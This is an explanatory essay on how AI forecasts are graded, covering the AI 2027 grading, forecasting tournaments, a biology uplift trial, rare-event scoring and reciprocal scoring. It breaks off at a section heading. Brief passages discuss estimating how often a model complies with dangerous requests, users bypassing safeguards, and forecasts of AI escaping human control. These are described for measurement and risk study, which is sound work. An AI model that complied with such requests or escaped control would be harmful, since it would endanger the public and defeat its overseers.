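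### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

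A grader can calculate such a multiplier by dividing the gain that occurred by the gain predicted for the same date, or by dividing the time the scenario allowed for a result by the time it took. The post defines the multiplier in words, and the individual calculations are in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's valuation roughly fits the second method. In the scenario, leading valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, a little over two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure after about six months, which gives a ratio of roughly 40%, close to the 44% that the project later quoted.

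The project's headline result in February 2026 was a pace of about 65%. Averages and medians across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project sensibly prefers the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about the pace of AI progress than direct indicators of capability. Computing power is also hard to check. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his audit, and the project itself describes "extremely wide uncertainty" about the largest training runs.

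The dates people take from the grading depend heavily on the choice of average. The scenario's takeoff starts in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. The project writes that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start in late 2027. The same arithmetic gives May 2027 at 84% and April 2028 at 58%.

#### Why averaging ratios is uneven

Suppose progress toward one predicted result was half as fast as predicted, and progress toward another was twice as fast. The average pace is 1.25 times the predicted pace, so progress seems 25% faster than predicted. If the grader instead averages how long each result took relative to the prediction, the figures are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, but now results took 25% longer than predicted on average. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

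For example, a member of the grading team explained in a comment at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that one of the project's category results, 80%, was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was at 44%. If the category contained one figure for each, revenue must have been at 116%. The geometric mean of the two is 71%, and the harmonic mean, which reflects the average time taken, is 64%. The ordinary average makes the scenario look more accurate here because a fast result can raise it without limit, while a stalled one can't count as less than zero.

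#### Where counting starts

A ratio of gains also depends on the starting value. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The predicted level was 14% too high. The predicted gain was much further off, because the score rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. If the project had started from 70%, the figure that Binksmith and colleagues gave in May 2025, the gain would have been 4.5 of 15 points, or 30%. Lowering the starting value by two points therefore raises the measured pace by more than half, but doesn't change the error in the level.

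The problem is worse for uplift, where the starting value is itself an estimate. After the project published the scenario, a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The project then lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and now thinks that uplift at the end of the year was about where it had originally placed the beginning. Measured from the original starting estimate, there was almost no progress. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) maintained that uplift had risen significantly over the year and that this method was "arguably" too harsh on the scenario. Measuring from the revised estimate would count the rise, but it would ignore the error in the original starting estimate, which was part of the forecast.

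Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is more useful for judging the model, but the second seems fairer for judging the track record, since readers saw the graph and may have acted on it.

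#### Delays and dropped predictions

A grader can also report a delay instead of a pace, which tends to make the forecast look better. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario, because its predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. But that means about five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of 83%. If that pace continued, the scenario's takeoff would begin four months late rather than one. The conclusion also overstated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores still hadn't reached the 85% predicted for mid-2025 by the end of the year.

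The scenario's authors regraded it in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method, and uses 75% as its working figure. At that pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. The rise from 65% to 75% is hard to interpret because the set of predictions changed. The update drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, which raises the average. It also drops the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which probably lowers the average because most of them had been on pace.

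Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed of progress, but less so for a track record, because a forecaster's early misses would gradually disappear from it. Also publishing a figure calculated on a fixed list of predictions would let readers see how much of the change came from faster progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, from AI to climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

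| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each result as a yes/no event that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Their log scores are 2.60 and 1.55. The experts did better under both rules, but both groups did worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. However, the institute presents these results as surprises, and selecting surprises makes any forecaster look bad (the forecaster's dilemma). The results are therefore better evidence of how the two groups compare than of how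 biased either was.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The institute's summary gives accuracy in standard deviations but doesn't name the underlying scoring rule.

The climate questions help explain how this could happen. Both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

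An average across all subjects can't show this pattern. If the scores were Brier scores, doing just 0.028 worse on each of the other 34 questions would cancel the experts' advantage of 0.24 on each of the four AI results. A forecaster incurs about that penalty by giving a 17% chance to something that doesn't happen. Averaging signed errors across subjects wouldn't show the pattern either, since underestimates of AI would offset overestimates of climate technology. The pattern is visible only when graders report signed errors for each subject separately.

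Under percentage error, the superforecasters' two climate errors would have been 40% for the cost of hydrogen and 3,100% for carbon removal. Both forecasts were too optimistic, which made the cost forecast too low and the carbon-removal forecast too high, and percentage error penalizes overestimates far more. If the errors were averaged, the carbon-removal question would account for almost all of the result.

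Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Forecasting no change works well for such questions but badly for AI benchmarks that rose rapidly, so the result doesn't mean that people should expect AI to stop advancing. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

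The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and the risks they expected by 2100. It concluded that short-term accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust. The accuracy scores pooled every subject, so accuracy on AI questions alone could still be related to beliefs about AI risk. With so few resolved AI questions, such a relationship would be hard to detect.

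### Dates that have not arrived

The Olympiad question was about the year in which AI would win a gold medal. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so graders could compare the result with everyone's forecast. If AI were not going to reach it until 2035, graders could not yet confirm that a late forecast was right. Graders can settle a question about an arrival date early only if the event happens early, so counting the milestones reached so far favours people who predicted early dates.

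Suppose there are twelve milestones. Four arrive after 1 year, four after 4 years and four after 10 years, but nobody can tell beforehand which will arrive when. One forecaster predicts 1 year for every milestone, and another predicts the median, 4 years. The grader averages the absolute errors over only the milestones reached so far.

| Time of grading | Milestones reached | Always "1 year" | Always "4 years" |
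|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 4 | 0 | 3 years |
| After 5 years | 8 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| After 10 years | 12 | 4 years | 3 years |

The forecaster who gave the median has the lowest error only once all twelve milestones have arrived. Reporting the median normally minimizes expected absolute error, but this no longer holds when the grader selects questions by their outcomes, scoring only the milestones that have already arrived.

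Grading only forecasts whose dates have passed has the opposite effect. After two years, the first forecaster has been wrong about eight of the twelve milestones, and the second hasn't been wrong about any, because none of her dates has passed. A critic can therefore make early forecasters look accurate or inaccurate by choosing which forecasts to count.

One remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability that each milestone will arrive by a fixed date. Every such question can be answered on that date, whether or not the milestone has arrived, so the grader can apply the Brier score to all of them. In the example, someone who gives each milestone a one-in-three chance of arriving within 2 years has a Brier score of 0.22. The forecaster who was certain of 1 year scores 0.67, and the one certain of 4 years scores 0.33. If forecasters have stated whole distributions over dates, the grader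 can do the same for every date up to the present and score later dates once they have passed. This method is a threshold-weighted CRPS.

The wording of a question can change the forecasts as well as the grades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which answers differed greatly between respondents who gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by a certain year and those who gave the year by which it would have a certain probability. A grader who converts one kind of answer into the other may be scoring a forecast that the person wouldn't have made if asked directly.

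Most forecasts of general AI are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The essay's success rate is 75% if we leave out the four undecided predictions, and 38% if we count them as failures. Neither figure is a sound estimate, because both count the "on track" predictions as successes, and that rating is a judgment about predictions that may still fail.

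The central prediction of *AI 2027* is in the same position. Its pace-of-progress figure uses early indicators in place of an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and assumes the pace will continue. From August 2026, the project's forecasts of arrival dates also apply only if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, a late arrival won't show that the forecasts were wrong. A grader would first have to decide whether the condition held, so it would help to define a slowdown in advance.

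### Counting hits

The simplest track record is a count of predictions that came true. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions count as half.

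A partial success is a prediction that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The forecasters grade their own predictions and publish a reason for every verdict. The amount of credit given for partial successes can change which years look good. The 2018 predictions had three hits, one partial success and four misses, while those from 2025 had two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The success rate for 2018 is almost twice that for 2025 if only full hits count (38% against 20%), but 2025 comes out slightly ahead if each partial success counts as half a hit (45% against 44%).

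The larger weakness is that a hit count ignores difficulty. Someone can get a very high success rate by predicting that leading AI companies will release new models next year. The State of AI Report acknowledges this and says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events. Its scorecard's open predictions for 2027 include an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model. The report's record of 33 hits out of 69 is extraordinary if other well-informed people gave those predictions a 10% chance on average, but ordinary if they gave them 50%. The report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers can't tell from the count which case applies.

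Stating forecasts as probabilities wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose one forecaster predicts ten events that everyone correctly considers 95% likely, and another predicts ten that others consider 10% likely but that she correctly considers 30% likely. The first can expect 9.5 hits and an average Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better), while the second can expect three hits and a score of 0.21. Only the second forecaster knows something that others don't, yet she looks worse on both measures. Her advantage appears only when the grader also scores the others on her ten questions, where they can expect 0.25.

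Deadlines also introduce a bias. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 American export controls focused on chips. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which also came true after the deadline. Such misses count against people who expect rapid change, even if they are right about the direction, whereas a tally of milestones already reached favours them.

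The report accepts the penalty on the grounds that a prediction should have to be right about timing. But for someone preparing for a new capability, a forecast that comes true a year late is much more useful than one that never comes true, and counting hits scores both as equally wrong. A forecaster could preserve this distinction by giving the probability that the prediction will come true within one, two and five years. The grader could then score each deadline separately and see whether the forecaster was wrong about what would happen or only about when.

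## Predictions of dangerous capabilities and rare harms

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk ratings for its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Epoch AI published the median forecasts and the results.

| Area of risk | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
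|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average Brier score on the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who gave every danger a 90% chance would have scored 0.01.

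That doesn't show that the 90% forecaster understood the risks. A person who says 90% to every question about danger, whatever the evidence, gets the same score here as an expert with good reasons for each answer. Their scores would differ only on a danger that didn't appear, and these questions include none. The persuasion question might have been one, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. If the answer had been No, the 90% forecaster's average would have risen from 0.01 to 0.21, while the survey's would have fallen to 0.23. In the long run, always saying 90% beats always saying 50% only if more than 70% of the dangers appear.

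The three questions are also closely related, since they concern one company's ratings of its own models in the same year. Suppose each rating had a 90% chance of rising under one theory and a 50% chance under another. If the ratings were independent, three rises would favour the first theory by 5.8 to 1. If they always rose or stayed put together, three rises would count as one and favour it by only 1.8 to 1. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

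The CBRN result was also a judgement call. The question was whether OpenAI would report a high rating before adding safeguards, but the company replaced its framework partway through the year. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. Metaculus' copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, shows a 10% forecast and no resolution. Without this question, the survey's average Brier score is 0.14, much better than always forecasting 50%.

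Under OpenAI's old framework, a model got a high CBRN rating if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were right to doubt that a model would meet the first condition but underestimated the chance of the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. These ratings are a company's judgement of what its model could help people do. Researchers have also measured what people actually do with such help, which forecasters overestimated.

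### Biology: too slow on the benchmark, too high in the laboratory

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

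The median respondent didn't expect models to match such a team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, and models had probably reached a second capability from the survey too. But graders can so far check only those of the survey's thirteen scenarios that arrived early, so this is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems.

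The laboratory evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. The three core tasks model the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had the internet but no instructor, and a random half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

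Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial's results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with language models and 12% without. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed 40.4% and 18.8%, which were even further off.

The next table scores forecasts for the group with language models. The last two rows are hypothetical.

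| Forecast of the success rate | Percentage error | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 16% | 208% | 1.6 doublings |
| All respondents: 27% | 419% | 2.4 doublings |
| Virologists: 40% | 669% | 2.9 doublings |
| 1% | 81% | 2.4 doublings |
| 0% | 100% | Infinite |

The forecasts of 27% and 1% are both wrong by a factor of 5.2, but percentage error makes the high one look five times as bad. The percentage error of a low forecast can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 0% would have beaten every group in the survey. The median forecast's error would be 23% if it were calculated from failures instead of successes.

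Percentage error would also have penalized the forecasts of when models would match the virologists, because respondents expected this to take longer than it did. Forecasters underestimated the danger here and overestimated it in the other case, but both times their number was too large.

#### How much the trial can settle

With so few successes, the percentage error is very sensitive to luck. The median forecast's error was 419%, but it would have been 316% if one more person in the language-model group had succeeded and 593% if one fewer had.

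The forecast of 27% was still clearly too high, since by a standard calculation the 95% confidence interval for the group's true success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. For the group without language models, the interval runs from about 3% to 14%, so the forecast of 12% may have been close to the truth.

The evidence on uplift is weaker than the evidence on success rates. The two median forecasts imply that people with language models would succeed 2.25 times as often as those without. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks, they estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range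 of 0.74 to 2.62.

People who had language models showed a clearer advantage in partial progress, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-culture task, 69% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. A grader who looks only at the final yes/no outcome misses this information.

Both biology results make sense if models became good at answering experts' questions before they became useful to beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The two errors suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon models would do well on benchmarks and overestimated how much that skill would help in the laboratory.

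The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

### Why rare events often reward false certainty

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 independent dangers a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If none happens, another forecaster who said 0% every time gets a perfect score. The table shows the average Brier scores for these two forecasters and a third who said 10% every time.

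| Dangers that happen | Chance of this | Says 0% | Says 2% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| One | 37% | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |
| Two | 19% | 0.0400 | 0.0388 | 0.0420 |
| Three | 6% | 0.0600 | 0.0580 | 0.0580 |

The forecaster who says 2% gives the correct probability for every danger, but she still loses more than a third of the time to a forecaster who denies them all. When she wins, it is usually by a tiny margin. The alarmed forecaster beats her only if at least four dangers happen, and the chance of that is about 2%.

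Switching to the log score doesn't help when none of the predicted events happens, because every proper scoring rule then gives the best score, or a tie for it, to whoever stated the lowest probabilities. The log score does make it much riskier to state a probability of zero, since a single event then brings an infinite penalty. But to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, a grader would need forecasts for 149 independent dangers that each have a 2% chance of occurring.

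If the dangers share a cause, a period in which none of them happens is even more likely. In the extreme case, where all 50 happen together or not at all, the chance of such a period is 98%.

In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research, 5% to an AI that outperforms the top human expert in every domain, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to an irreversible loss of control. If these were independent, the chance that none would happen would be 83%. But Cotra thinks the last three would mostly follow from the first, so the chance is closer to 90%. Someone who said 0% to all four would have about a 90% chance of beating her, even if her probabilities were exactly right. If none of the four happened, her average penalty would be only 0.003, so the result would support almost no conclusion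 about either forecaster.

#### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

The two annual epidemic risks in the biology study, 0.3% and 1.5%, have very different implications for policy. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% every year and another says 1.5%. The gap between their total log scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. A ratio of 20 to 1 is a reasonable standard for preferring one forecaster, and it corresponds to a gap of about 3.

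In a year with an epidemic, the higher forecast gains log 5, or 1.61. In a year without one, it loses 0.0121. If the true risk is 1.5%, its average gain per year is

0.015 × 1.61 − 0.985 × 0.0121 = 0.0122

Dividing 3 by 0.0122 gives about 245 years. If the true risk is 0.3%, the lower forecast would take about 410 years to build the same lead. Twenty years without an epidemic would favour the lower forecast by only 1.3 to 1, and a single epidemic would favour the higher one by 5 to 1.

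This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months. Researchers can't judge the forecasts from so little information with any scoring rule, so they have looked for other things to score.

### Measuring rare behaviour directly

A developer can sometimes measure a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. A language model may comply with a dangerous request only once in a million attempts. If it receives a million such requests, the chance that it complies at least once is 63%. In a test of 1,000 requests, it would refuse every one 99.9% of the time.

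Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that a model's answer to each test query shows the harmful behaviour, even if no answer in the test did. In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest is a one-in-1,000 query and the tenth riskiest is roughly a one-in-100 query. For the ten riskiest queries, they plot −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the query's rarity. They then extend a straight line through the points to predict how risky a one-in-90,000 query will be.

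They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries. For instructions on making dangerous substances, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000.

| | Straight line through the riskiest queries | Bell curve through all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | Below 0.02 | Below 0.02 |
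| Average log error (powers of ten) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The absolute errors are small because the probabilities are small. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasts of 0.001% and 10% are both wrong by a factor of 100, but the high one has 100 times the absolute error. A grader who used only absolute error would strongly favour methods that forecast almost no risk. Jones and colleagues also report the log error because it reveals misses among small probabilities.

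They also count underestimates separately because, they say, these give developers "a false sense of security". They call both methods biased, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time. This definition makes the median the target, and by that standard the straight-line method tends to overestimate risk and the bell curve tends to underestimate it.

A count of underestimates is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. A method that forecast a probability of 100% for every query would never underestimate, but it would be useless to the developer. The count also doesn't reflect how large each underestimate is. When Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would exceed a given level of risk, the bell curve's moderate underestimates of the riskiest queries led to enormous underestimates of their frequency. Its average log error was between 3.3 and 4.0 orders of magnitude,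 compared with about 0.8 for the straight line.

Direct measurement has limits too. Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, but attackers adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Most importantly, the method requires a model that the developer can query repeatedly, so it cannot estimate the chance of an epidemic in 2028, because that year will happen only once.

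### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. It proposes that tournaments also score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the main method. An organiser divides forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asks each person to predict the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to work hard and forecast accurately, the best way to predict the other group's median is to work out the correct answer.

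Karger and colleagues tested this on ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, another (the reciprocal group) for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by luck. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group rewarded for closeness to the outcome, and both were more accurate than the third.

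On a second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the group paid for accuracy. However, this measure is flawed. People had stated five percentiles for each quantity, and Karger and colleagues added up the squared distances from all five to the outcome. In their example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her percentiles for a day's temperature, and the outcome is 75. Her penalty is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if she had entered 80 degrees five times. Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by reporting their mean, so this measure rewards them for entering that number five times and pretending to be certain. The reciprocal group's worse result might mean only that it gave wider ranges. Quantile loss would have been a fairer test.

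#### When the other group is wrong

The experiment is encouraging for questions where people can look up recent data and expect others to do the same. It doesn't show that the method works when most forecasters share a mistaken belief.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.5% but expects the other group's median to be 0.3%. If she cares only about the prize, her best answer is 0.3%. Karger and colleagues' own model also allows for people who care about the truth. With a weight of α on being right and π on matching the others, and squared penalties for both, the best forecast is

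(α × her own estimate + π × the others' expected forecast) ÷ (α + π)

If matching the others matters three times as much to her as being right, she should report 0.6%. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased. In that case, the two numbers being averaged are the same, and a larger prize only encourages more effort. If the others are biased, a larger prize moves her report further from what she believes.

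They acknowledge this problem and reply that people with excellent records are unlikely to share a bias. But those records mostly come from short-term geopolitical questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of under 10% to four AI results that later occurred, so two panels of them might have agreed closely and earned good scores for wrong forecasts. A reciprocal score in the biology study would have penalised anyone who correctly predicted that models would match the virologists in 2025.

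Karger and colleagues list other ways the method can fail. Everyone might settle on an easy answer, such as zero, and collect the prize without doing research. Someone with private information has a reason to ignore it if the others won't have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 rivals has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would have to keep the teams anonymous.

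Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* is enthusiastic about reciprocal scoring but doubts it would persuade outsiders. People who distrusted ordinary experts on Covid-19 policy would have had the same reason to distrust a panel of forecasters who agreed. Reciprocal scores are therefore best seen as a way to motivate careful work on questions that have no answer yet, not as evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

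#### A vote share reported as a probability

Questions about other people's judgements are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked the experts what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

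The share of votes an expert expects an outcome to get can be higher or lower than the probability she gives that outcome. Suppose she thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. An expected share of 23% then implies a 19% chance of rapid progress. If she thinks the panel would be more divided, with 60% choosing "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20% otherwise, the same expected share implies a 7.5% chance.

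The question also doesn't make clear whether forecasters should report a mean or a median. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and is sure the panel will be unanimous either way. Her mean forecast for the share of votes going to "rapid" is 23%, but her median is zero, because she thinks "rapid" will probably get no votes. If the institute grades answers by absolute error, her best answer is zero, which a reader might take to mean she thinks rapid progress is impossible. The institute would have to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly to find out how likely experts think it is, and it could still settle the question by the panel's majority vote in 2030.

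### Near-term indicators and conditional forecasts

Another substitute is to score people on earlier events that bear on the danger, such as the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the trial's results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. So they thought the trial was relevant, but that even a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk.

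Forecasting an indicator accurately is weak evidence of judging the danger itself accurately. The 15 people who did best on the trial's questions had a median risk estimate of 0.18% before the results, not far below the 0.3% for the whole sample. They might be better judges of the risk, or only better judges of what beginners can do in a laboratory. Twelve questions about a single trial can't show which is true, for the same reason that three ratings from one company can't.

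Learning the results may also have made people too confident in their next forecasts. The median forecast for a 2026 repeat was a 7% success rate with language models, and the middle half of forecasters fell between 6% and 7.5%. They had seen one another's earlier forecasts, so some of their agreement comes from copying. The range is still narrow for a quantity most had just overestimated by a large factor, especially since the models in a repeat would be much more capable.

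#### What an "if" can be scored on

The 1.5% epidemic risk in the biology study is a forecast conditional on models matching the top virologists. If models never reach that level, graders normally cancel the question, so nobody learns whether the forecast was good.

A grader can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent even without an outcome. The overall risk must equal the average of the risk if a condition holds and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. If someone puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if models match the virologists by early 2026, they can give that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The study reported medians across different people, which needn't follow this rule exactly, but the low implied chance fits respondents' belief that models wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030.

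Since models met the condition in 2025, those experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%, unless they have learned something that lowers it. Parry and colleagues' respondents, surveyed after o3 had matched the virologists, still gave a median of about 0.3%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But people's actual estimates may rise much less than the conditional forecasts implied, which is a reason for caution about policies triggered by a benchmark score.

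Conditional forecasts are also poor evidence about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 deaths with and without a government mask requirement. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the requirement, because governments are more likely to impose one when the epidemic is severe. Similarly, models may be most likely to match virologists early in a world where AI is advancing quickly in every field. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could then partly reflect dangers unrelated to virology advice.

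In the same study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some of that difference might reflect other precautions, which governments that pass such laws may also be taking. Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. Forecasters would then be estimating the effect of the policy itself, but no outcome could settle the question, because we can't observe the same world both with and without the policy.

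## Choosing a score when a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Underestimating a danger often does far more harm than overestimating it. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, give the example of an official who needs to know how high a river will rise. A forecast that is too low can lead to deaths, while one that is too high leads to needless evacuations and wasted sandbags. They argue that the official may be better off with a forecast that is deliberately too high, produced with an error measure that penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

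The alternative is to forecast honestly and account for the unequal harm from misses and false alarms when making the decision. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (Abolghasemi and Bean, 2022) studies a contest in which entrants forecast a university's electricity demand and solar power, then used the forecasts to schedule classes and batteries. The electricity bill included a charge that rose with the square of peak demand, so the most accurate forecast didn't necessarily lead to the lowest bill. Abolghasemi and Bean propose keeping the forecasting model unchanged and adjusting its final forecasts to reduce the bill.

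Supporters of an unequal score can point out that the official may have time for only one number, and that the forecaster knows best how much higher the river might rise. The argument for honest forecasts is that the harm from a missed flood or a false alarm differs between readers, and they can't remove someone else's caution from a number unless they know how much was added. Both approaches are sound if everyone knows which number the forecaster is giving and the score suits that number. Gneiting's two remedies are meant to ensure this.

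### Why nine to one means the 90th percentile

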